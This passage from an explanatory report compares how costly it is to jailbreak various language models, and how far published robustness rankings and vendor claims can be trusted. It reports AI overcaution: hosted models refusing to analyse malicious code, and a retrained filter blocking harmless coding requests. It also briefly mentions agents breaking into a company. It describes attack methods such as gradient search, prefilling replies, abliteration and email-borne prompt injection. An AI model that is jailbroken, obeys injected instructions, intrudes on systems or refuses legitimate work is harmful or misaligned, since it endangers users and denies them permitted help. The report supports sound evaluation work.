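| Tulu 3 8B, before any fine-tuning | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| after training on example answers | 52 | never | never |
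| after training on people's preferences | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| final version | 26 | 72 | 504 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 31 | never |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |

*(TFLOPs per request needed to reach a 50% success rate; "never" means not within ten steps.)*

All three attacks reached a 100% success rate within ten steps on Tulu 3 before fine-tuning, so they would look equally effective if compared by success rate at that budget. But gradient search needed more than six times as much computing as the disguises to reach 50%. Later training also made Tulu 3 easier to break. The disguises needed about half as much computing to break the final version as to break the version trained only on example answers.

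Neither PAIR nor gradient search reached 50% success on that more resistant version of Tulu 3, but PAIR achieved seven times as much success per unit of computing. Recording both results as "never" doesn't show this difference, so Ehghaghi and colleagues also report the average height of the curve divided by the computing spent, which can be calculated even when an attack doesn't reach 50%.

Gradient search took 20 times as much computing on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but most of that increase would have occurred even if the larger model had been just as easy to fool. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the computing needed for each step of the attack grows roughly in proportion. With the disguises, the computing needed rose less than threefold.

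Attackers can also choose their method, so the lowest number in each row matters most. The extra safety training made Qwen3 4B much easier to break by gradient search, apparently because the training had used only attacks in ordinary language. But the disguises still took the least compute, and the amount they needed rose slightly, from 21 to 25 TFLOPs. The compute needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

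These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. For a commercial chatbot, an outsider often cannot calculate how much computing an attack uses, because developers seldom disclose how many parameters their models have. Computing is therefore a good unit for comparing attacks on open-weight models, but not for comparing commercial products.

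### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time to get help with biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, a factor of about 40. The experts used a publicly known attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, gives more comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about five hours. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

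Measuring expert time captures the work of inventing new attacks, which an automated search leaves out. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. Even at $500 an hour, the institute's six hours would cost $3,000, well below the $14,200 that FAR.AI's method assigns when it finds nothing. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-defended version.

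Results for GPT-5.6 were similar. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had itself used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

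Time to attack is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies says. Each figure may describe one team's success on one system, with no way to tell how much of it was luck. Experts also learn from each system they break, so one they attack later may look weaker than it is. Gleave estimates that FAR.AI takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models, much longer than the hours the institute needed for GPT-5.5.

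Access may account for some of the difference. OpenAI gave the institute's team non-public prototypes for tests of its biological safeguards, let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some defences so the team could test the others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. A fair comparison would have the same people attack every system with the same access, in varied order.

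### What the price assumes

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its software and list of techniques. They exclude the cost of building those, so a novice starting from nothing would pay more. A skilled attacker might pay much less. More than three quarters of the expert's choices worked on Grok 4.5, so someone with the same judgment could expect one of their first two choices to work, and would spend most of the money confirming that it did.

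FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, because running a separate search against every model for every goal would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they rank equal on the test but adaptive attackers might find one much cheaper to break.

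FAR.AI replies that its figures are relative and indicate how difficult the search is, not what an attack would sell for. It calls the leaderboard a floor, a minimum that any well-defended model should pass. This is a good answer for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because stronger attackers could only make their results worse. It is a weaker answer for ranking the best models, because a different set of attacks could separate them. It is also hard to square with the announcement, which opens with dollar figures and describes every frontier model as having "a price to break".

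### The second use of an attack

All three measures mainly count the effort of finding an attack, but reusing one may take almost no effort. If a method costs $10,000 to find and its inventor posts it online, the next thousand users pay only for their own messages. The institute's ten-minute success shows how little time a known attack can take.

Attacks can also carry over between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran gradient search only on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the resulting strings to the much larger Qwen3 8B, where they worked on 15% of the requests. More searching on the small model soon stopped helping, which limited how much computation this approach could save.

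How long an attack method stays cheap depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. The Cognitive Revolution quotes Gleave comparing jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws, which attackers can exploit quietly for a while but lose once heavy use attracts attention. Retraining filters is cheap, but retraining the main model is slow and expensive. Two systems that each cost $10,000 to break offer very different protection if one developer blocks a known method within a day and the other takes three months. The published prices don't include this delay. Developers of open-weight models cannot block a method on copies people have already downloaded.

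### Moving to the weakest system

An attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose which chatbot to break, so the cost of getting help is the lowest cost of breaking any sufficiently capable system within reach. By FAR.AI's formula, getting help with chemical weapons costs $102, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times as robust would not change that figure. If Grok 4.5 became as robust as Claude Fable 5, the cost would rise only to $307, because attackers could switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

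In biology, all four models withstood the search, so even the cheapest of them to break is expensive. Attackers could still turn to open-weight models, which the leaderboard does not yet include. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, and expects misuse to shift to these models if the major American developers all adopt strong safeguards.

Strong safeguards on the best models can still be worthwhile, because the alternatives may be less capable. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading proprietary ones. If only well-defended systems have a dangerous ability at first, defenders have time to prepare before it becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It exists only if every frontier developer has strong safeguards, since one poorly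 defended system with the same ability would end it.

The argument does not apply to most prompt injections. A thief who wants to empty one company's account has to attack that company's assistant, and gains nothing from a weaker assistant elsewhere. The right measure for the company is therefore the cost of breaking its own assistant. FAR.AI's prices do not provide this measure because its search covered only jailbreaks.

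## How far published comparisons agree

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks four models, but it can't show how much of the ranking comes from the models rather than from FAR.AI's own attacks, goals and judge. One way to check is to compare it with another organisation's test of the same models. Several organisations were publishing comparisons by December 2026, but they do not all measure the same thing.

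### Six comparisons side by side

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports on each major new model and includes results for 54 models on help with chemical and biological weapons. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, which sells network and security products, compared 15 proprietary models. F5, another security vendor, updates two scores every month in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (F5 Labs, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, according to *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

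The sixth comparison is official. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model in July.

| Comparison | Imagined attacker | Attacks and attempts | What the judge decides | System tested | Date | Tester's interests |
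|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Someone seeking chemical or biological weapons | Private jailbreaks, in one message or several; chance of success in one attempt | Whether the safeguards broke | Each new model | Rolling, to December 2026 | Sells testing and safety training to developers |
| Artificial Analysis | A motivated person seeking help with widely condemned harms | Four public test sets, plus common jailbreak techniques | Refusal or compliance | Hosted models as sold; open-weight models without filters | December 2026 | Wrote its list of risks with model makers |
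| Conley and Chang | Someone seeking any of many kinds of prohibited content | One message, or a conversation that adapts | Whether the attacker's objective was met | Models without a customer's system prompt or filters | May 2026 | Cisco sells AI security products |
| F5 Labs | An attacker of a company's chatbot or agent | Common jailbreaks and injections; multi-step attacks on agents | Harmful or prohibited output | Models, and models acting as agents | Monthly | F5 sells AI security products |
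| Tech Against Terrorism | A terrorist planning an attack | Hundreds of requests | Score out of 100 | Original models and versions stripped of safeguards | October 2026 | Campaigns against terrorist use of technology |
| CAISI | None | None | Whether the model solved the task | US models with filters off (in the Kimi K3 test) | May and July 2026 | US agency comparing US and Chinese models |

The official evaluations mainly measured capability, so they don't rank models by robustness. CAISI measured what DeepSeek V4 Pro could do, without testing its safeguards. In the July evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, but the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The one finding about resistance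 is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluation has no equivalent result for the American models, so it can't show whose safeguards are better.

Tech Against Terrorism's test is closer to the subject, but it seems to measure how readily a model complies with requests more than how well it resists attack, since the pilot sent each request once with no jailbreak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the full test, but one of the jailbreaks that Park and colleagues tried on the same model succeeded 54% of the time.

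That leaves Gray Swan, Cisco, F5 and, for part of its score, Artificial Analysis.

### One tester, two rankings

Cisco's study shows how much a ranking can change even when the tester and the models stay the same. Conley and Chang ran two tests on each model. In the single-turn test, the attacker sent only one message. In the multi-turn test, the attacker continued the conversation, rewording refused requests or building up to a request gradually.

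Across the 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, and GPT-5.4's from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate in the single-turn test, at about 34%, and the lowest in the multi-turn test, at 7.89%.

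Extra turns can't make the same goal harder to achieve, because an attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after one message. The falls must therefore come from other differences between the two tests. The tests use different prompts, and the multi-turn rate is calculated per attack, with an average of nearly five attacks per conversation, so the gap between a model's two rates doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

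One setting changed the results as much as the choice of test did. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Its multi-turn ASR was 43.47% with reasoning and 88.30% without, and its single-turn ASR was about ten points lower with reasoning. A company that reads the result for "Grok 4.1 Fast" with reasoning and then deploys the model without it could get a system with about twice the multi-turn ASR it expected.

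Conley and Chang sort the models into three bands by multi-turn rate: two above 70%, five between 23% and 44%, and eight below 17%. Their data hardly support a finer ranking. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so a rate of 13% has a margin of error of about three points if the attacks are independent. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations. If attacks within a conversation succeed or fail together, the margin is closer to seven points, and the rates in the lowest band span only 8.3 points.

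### Models that appear in several tests

F5's two scores make a good comparison with Cisco's because the firms tested many of the same models in the same few months. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) measures resistance to multi-step attacks on agents. Higher is better for both. The F5 scores in the table are from March 2026, except those for the GPT-5.4 models, which are from April.

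| Model | Cisco multi-turn ASR | F5 ARS | F5 CASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 98.05 | 95.47 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% | 91.90 | 89.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% | 87.22 | 89.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 95.01 | 96.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% | 94.33 | 96.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 94.57 | 96.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% | 90.51 | 96.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.50% | 89.56 | 92.58 |
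| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 85.68 | 94.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | – | 64.44 |

Gemini 3 Pro is far behind on both measures that include it. Other tests also agree about the extremes. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 highest on CASI, with 98.01, and Grok 4.5 lowest, with 45.20. Those two models were also at opposite ends of FAR.AI's results, which used different attacks and a different measure.

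Among the other nine models in the table, agreement depends on the kind of attack. ARS, F5's score for multi-step attacks, puts 27 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the same order as Cisco's multi-turn test. CASI, F5's score for common attacks, does so for only 16, and random ordering would average 18. So ARS predicts a fair amount about how these models compare in a long conversation, but CASI predicts almost nothing.

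The GPT-5.4 family shows the difference most clearly. The full GPT-5.4 beats its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, on CASI, but does worse than either of them on ARS and in Cisco's multi-turn test. One such reversal could be an accident, but two separate firms found one using separate attacks, which makes it much more likely that the larger model is weaker against a persistent attacker.

The reason may be that simple attack tests partly measure general ability. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on static robustness tests closely track a model's capability, while scores under adaptive attack track it much less closely. Davies reports a similarly weak link in data from a contest with Gray Swan, where more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust. He attributes the large gains to targeted investment, for example in filters around the model.

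An unusual attack can reverse the usual ranking of models. F5 Labs describes an experiment by Ying Su and colleagues, who gave models a distorted moral rule and asked them to judge an action by it. In one story a traveller accidentally kills a farmer's only goat and leaves too little money to replace it. Told only that human life matters more than animal life, GPT-4.1-mini judged this acceptable. Such attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on the small Llama 3.1 8B, 86.7% on GPT-5 and 89.2% on Claude Sonnet 4, which had one of the best CASI scores of its time. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are more inclined to reason within whatever frame they are given. A business whose agent decides on refunds might care more about this weakness than about whether the model gives out bomb recipes.

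Results for one model are also weak evidence about others with the same brand. Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 on CASI in April, and Grok 4.5 scored half that in August. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came fifth in August, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

Fewer results are available for comparing the newest models. Gray Swan's single-attempt break rates for chemical and biological weapons are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The models rank in the same order in both domains, but because one company wrote both tests, this supports the ranking less than matching results from a second tester would.

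### Why refusing everything must not win

A system that refused every request would come first on every figure so far. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index to avoid this. It sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, then measures the share of harmful requests the model refuses (R) and the share of harmless requests it answers (A). The index is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two, so R counts for more.

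The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones. If they were about cooking and holidays, a crude filter that blocked every mention of chemistry would get full marks for both R and A. Including harmless questions about chemistry would show that the filter blocks those too.

The kind of mean matters as well. In an ordinary weighted average,

score = w × R + (1 − w) × A,

a system that refuses everything has R = 1 and A = 0, so it scores w. With a weight of 0.6 on refusal, that is 60 out of 100. It would lose to any good system but beat a mediocre one that refused 55% of harmful requests and answered 65% of harmless ones, which would score 59. A weighted harmonic mean,

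score = 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/A),

falls to zero as A does, so refusing everything earns nothing.

F5's combined score may reward a program for refusing everything. F5 lists each model's security score, its average performance on tests of ability, and a combined score. The published numbers fit a weighted average with 60% on security and 40% on performance. By that formula, a program that answered every message with "no" would score 0.60, with full marks for security and none for performance. That is higher than GPT-5.5's combined score of 0.55 in June 2026.

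Microsoft's small Phi-4 model came close to being such a program in August. It ranked seventh on the ARS table, ahead of many stronger models, with an average performance of 4.9%.

Over-refusal can also weaken security. Hugging Face had to analyse malicious code that OpenAI's agents left behind when they broke into the company. According to F5 Labs, the leading hosted models refused to process the code, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The hosted models score better than GLM-5.2 (74.65 on CASI) for refusing attackers, but Hugging Face could not use them for this work.

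Systems that behave differently can get the same composite score, so buyers need to see both the refusal rate and the answer rate. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.6 and answering harmless ones 0.4, a system that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 89, as does one that refuses 85% and answers 95%. The first suits a public chatbot that strangers might ask about pathogens, and the second suits a chemistry department.

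The two rates are also hardest to separate in chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built with NIST's evaluation centre for questions whose answers could serve either research or an attack. Refusing such a question may be a success or a failure, depending on who is asking. Artificial Analysis avoids this difficulty for now by covering only harms with no legitimate use.

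### Open-weight and hosted models

Open-weight models generally do worse in these comparisons. In F5's August results, GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 models for ability but 24th on CASI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sixth and 28th, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked tenth and 22nd. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) likewise reports that open models fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents.

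There are exceptions in both directions. The open-weight models Nemotron 3 Ultra, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M3 made F5's top ten in August, while Grok 4.5, which xAI does not release for download, came last. F5 Labs concludes that the weakness "follows the model rather than the license".

The gap looks larger or smaller depending on the attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested four models on established public benchmarks and gave Claude Opus 4.8 an overall score of 94.95. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored less than 1.5 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with 78.90, though it still scored 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks.

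FAR.AI tested the same DeepSeek model in May and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three simple attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The easiest, which took about 15 minutes, had been published on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

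The two results are compatible because Ubicloud's jailbreak score comes from two attack methods that researchers have known for years, and a model can resist those while failing against a newer one. FAR.AI's result should carry more weight with anyone worried about misuse, because one easy attack that works every time matters more than many that fail.

The pattern was the same six months later. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests. The figure rose to as much as 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer.

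That attack shows why hosted and open-weight models are hard to compare fairly. The operator of a hosted model decides whether customers may write part of the reply or replace the system prompt, but someone who has downloaded a model can always do both. A test that attacks both kinds of model through an ordinary account may therefore miss some of the open-weight model's weaknesses.

A person who downloads a model can also edit its parameters to remove its tendency to refuse, a process called abliteration. According to The Express Tribune, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score in Tech Against Terrorism's test from 97 to about 3. Both scores are correct, but the first applies to a school that runs the original model and the second to a terrorist who alters the same download.

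Few attackers would have to edit out a model's safeguards themselves, since Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertising uncensored or unprotected models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorist groups were using the models it tested. Its headline result, that three in five models failed, depends partly on how many stripped versions it included, because these failed every test. Adding more of them would raise the share even if no developer's safeguards got worse.

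Hosted and open-weight models differ most in what happens after someone finds a flaw. F5 Labs reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that Amazon researchers soon described a way to make it write code for exploiting software flaws. After a US government order restricting foreign access, Anthropic suspended the model worldwide for 18 days. It returned on 1 July with a retrained filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. DeepSeek can't suspend or add a filter to copies of its open-weight model V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

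### Why rankings go out of date

F5 scored the repaired version of Fable 5 in August, so a test from June would have measured a different product with the same name. Developers replace models even faster than they repair them. Cisco published its study in May 2026, and by November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released flagship models newer than any it covers.

Tests change too, and readers can easily mistake this for a change in the models. These are CASI scores for three models over four months:

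| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

Every model on both the May and June F5 Labs lists scored lower in June, and every model on both the July and August lists scored higher in August. These included Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model whose published parameters are fixed. The most likely explanation is that F5 changed its attacks, as it did in October 2025 when it added a new jailbreak, although a change in how the models were hosted could also have contributed. F5 described June's results as declines by the models, with the Qwen family "surrendering ten to eighteen points each".

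The three models' scores are close together in May and August but far apart in June and July. Haiku leads Nano by about 7 points in May, 19 in June and 6 in August. Haiku is ahead every month, so here too the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. It is useful to include the same open-weight model in every edition of a test as a control, because if its score changes, the test has probably changed.

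A recently dated table may contain older test results. Haiku 4.5's ARS is 94.57 in all eight monthly tables from November 2025 to June 2026, while its CASI changes almost every month, which suggests that F5 carried the old ARS result forward. ARS results didn't change substantially until August, when GPT-5.4 Mini took first place and Claude Opus 4.5 was at 88.71, down from 98.05 in March. F5's CASI table for February 2026 also matches all ten rows of the April table to the second decimal, presumably by mistake.

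Another problem with public tests is that developers can train on them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what this might look like, though for ability rather than robustness. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set it performed like one released eight months earlier. It scored 90% against Claude Opus 4.6's 91% on a public science test, but 44% against Opus's 60% on an unpublished programming test.

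CAISI fixed its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, or it may have reported only the tests on which its model did well. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and either could inflate a safety score just as easily. Four of the five parts of Artificial Analysis's index are public evaluations, so its scores are likely to become less informative as developers prepare for those evaluations.

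Gray Swan's private test items avoid this problem, but because outsiders can't check them, the company's own incentives matter more.

### What the testers sell

Gray Swan earns its income from the industry it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers automated attacks, human red teams, comparisons with rival models, and training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. A changelog entry for the Frontier Hazard Tracker from 2 December 2026 lists results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be ranking a model that carries its own name.

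None of this shows that Gray Swan has distorted a result, and it publishes a policy on independence. A subtler risk comes from the automated attacker it offers customers. The attacker is trained on strategies from Gray Swan's public contests, which also supply attacks for its benchmarks. A developer that pays to practise against it could learn to resist Gray Swan's style of attack without seeing a private test item. The developer's score would then rise faster than its system's resistance to other attackers.

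Cisco and F5 have a different incentive. Both sell protection for AI systems, so alarming results are good for business, and Cisco wrote in its subtitle that frontier models "collapse under iterative pressure". But this incentive would mostly lead a tester to make every model look weak. It gives neither company an obvious reason to rank GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.4 Mini, so their agreement on that ranking is more believable than either company's percentages.

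The rankings are also not fully independent of one another. Cisco and Gray Swan both supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index, and Artificial Analysis developed the list with Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models. If all these testers leave out the same kind of harm, comparing their rankings won't reveal the omission. Agreement between F5 and FAR.AI about Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 is better evidence, since F5 is a vendor, FAR.AI is a nonprofit, and neither is listed as a partner.

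## What buyers and governments can require

A published ranking may cover a version of the product that the buyer will never use, tested under conditions the buyer did not choose. Buyers can get better evidence by asking vendors specific questions and testing the product in the form they will use, and they can write some protections into the contract. Governments can make similar demands of every developer at once.

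### An evidence sheet for vendors

A security officer can learn a good deal from one page of requests. The right-hand column lists answers that call for a follow-up.

| Ask the vendor for | Be wary of |
|---|---|
| The exact product tested, with its model version, reasoning level, system prompt, filters and test date | "Our latest model" |
| What the attackers knew, what access they had and how many attempts they made | "Industry-standard red teaming" |
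| The attack goals, or a confidential look at them | A list that no outsider may see |
| The kinds of attack, including adaptive attacks and prompt injections | Only well-known public jailbreaks |
| The judge, and its error rates on this product | One overall accuracy figure |
| The number of goals tried, and the number achieved after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, for each domain | A percentage without the counts |
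| The share of ordinary requests that the product refuses | No figure |
| Who ran the test, who paid and who could edit the report | "Independently validated", without a name |
| Attacks reported since the test, and the time each took to fix | "None" |

"None" is a poor answer from a vendor asked about reported attacks, because it may only mean that nobody had a way to report one. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier vendors that offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

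The question about ordinary requests matters because stronger safeguards often interfere with legitimate work. The filter that Anthropic retrained for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks one method of attack more than 99% of the time, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A software company that looked only at the 99% figure would overlook the disruption to its own programmers.

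Anthropic has also published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters are meant to block. The list includes penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. A firm that sells such tests can therefore learn before buying that Fable 5 is probably the wrong product for it.

Many vendors build on a larger developer's model and have only that developer's test results. Those results are useful, but they don't cover the vendor's own system prompt, tools and filters, so the buyer has to test these.

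### Two figures that cannot be ranked

Suppose a city council wants an assistant that reads residents' emails, drafts replies and books repair visits. Vendor A reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2% with one attempt per goal. Vendor B reports 18% with a hundred attempts.

Repeating A's attacks a hundred times could give almost any success rate from 1.2% to about 70%, a range that includes B's 18%. The rate would stay at 1.2% if the attacks achieved only the same few goals every time. It would rise to 1 − 0.988^100, or about 70%, if every goal had the same odds and the attempts were independent. By the same reasoning, B's rate with one attempt could be anywhere from 0.2% to 18%, a range that includes A's 1.2%.

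The two figures therefore don't show which product is more robust. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could also push A's rate above 70%. The vendors probably used different goals, attacks and judges, so even if B supplied its one-attempt rate, the council could not safely compare it with A's.

The council needs to test both products under the same conditions. It sets each one up as it would in real use, with its own system prompt, the vendor's usual filters, and copies of the mailbox and booking system filled with invented residents. The testers write 100 goals, each an action that no email should be able to trigger, such as cancelling a neighbour's repair or forwarding someone's address. They then give one automated attacker 100 attempts at each goal on each product. In each attempt, the attacker plants instructions in an email, and software checks the outgoing mail and bookings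 to see whether the assistant obeyed. The testers also send 200 ordinary emails to find out how well each product does its job.

The results might look like this:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved after 1 attempt | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Goals achieved after 10 attempts | 11 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Goals achieved after 100 attempts | 52 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Ordinary emails handled correctly | 194 of 200 | 189 of 200 |

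In this example both vendors' figures were accurate, and B is the better choice. Anyone can email a council as often as they like, so the result after 100 attempts is the relevant one, and a gap of 34 goals is far too large to be chance. The small differences after one and ten attempts could easily be chance. If the assistant read only staff messages, and the council suspended any account that sent a few suspicious ones, the test would give no good reason to prefer either product on security, and the council could choose on price or quality.

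The test takes 20,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 at five cents each. Writing the goals and building the copies would take additional time. A hundred goals are too few to detect a small difference, but such a difference would seldom decide a purchase.

### What to put in the contract

A test result applies to one version of the product, and hosted products change often. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce any change to the model, the filters or the tools, and to let the buyer retest. Since repeating the full test every time would be impractical, the buyer can rerun the attacks that worked before, along with a sample of ordinary tasks, after each change and run the full test only for a new model.

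The retest should include old attacks, even though the vendor has had time to block them, because Struppek and colleagues found that a published jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. It should also include ordinary tasks, because an update like Anthropic's June filter can improve security while making the product less useful. The contract should let the vendor release an urgent fix before a retest, as long as the buyer can test it soon afterwards and leave without penalty if the results are much worse.

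Buyers also need permission to attack the product, which a vendor's standard terms may forbid. The contract should name the people or firms who may test, give them a separate environment, and protect them from account bans and legal action. It should also commit the vendor to acting on what they find. Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, gets no guarantee that they will act on its findings. They listen, but they dispute how serious the findings are and set their own timetables for fixes. A buyer, unlike an outside researcher, can use a contract to insist on deadlines.

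Third, buyers and governments can require notice of new attacks. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the leading American AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. It warns that rules which confuse them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. A contract that promises only notice of "security issues" can have the same problem. The vendor might send so many warnings that nobody reads them, or wait until an attack has caused damage before sending any.

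A contract can have separate clauses for new attack techniques, actual attacks, and shutdowns. The first could require the vendor to tell the buyer within three days about any new attack technique that works on the buyer's version of the product, even if nobody has yet used it to cause harm. The second could require a report within 24 hours of an actual attack on the buyer's data. The third could settle who may switch the assistant off, who keeps the logs, and what the buyer will use while it is off.

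Buyers can easily neglect to test substitute systems. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access within hours of its letter to Anthropic. A company whose agents depended on Fable 5 needed a substitute that evening. A substitute is an unknown risk if nobody has tested it by attacking it in the company's own setup.

A large bank or a government department can negotiate such terms, but a school usually has to accept the vendor's. Schools can band together or buy through a public body that negotiates for them. Otherwise they have to rely on rules that apply to every customer.

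### Requiring developers to test

The simplest rule requires developers to test their products, as the European Union's AI Act does in two places. Article 15 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, but doesn't specify an attack success rate or a number of attempts.

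Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed on amendments that postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

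No U.S. federal statute imposes a general duty to test leading models for resistance to attack. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test AI before using it for purposes with a high impact on people's rights or safety, but it covers only the government's own use.

A duty to test is easy to justify, but a developer can meet it with weak tests. Trying fifty old jailbreaks counts as testing, as does spending months on adaptive attacks. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which should rule out the weaker approach if the Commission checks developers' methods.

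Opponents object that testing burdens small firms, and the burden is real for a start-up with five employees, particularly if it has to hire weapons experts to write the goals. But a start-up that builds on another company's model needs to test only what it has added, as in the council's example, without repeating that company's weapons tests. Article 55 divides the work similarly, since its duties fall on developers of the largest models, who can easily afford them. FAR.AI's automated search cost only a few thousand dollars for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the work of building it.

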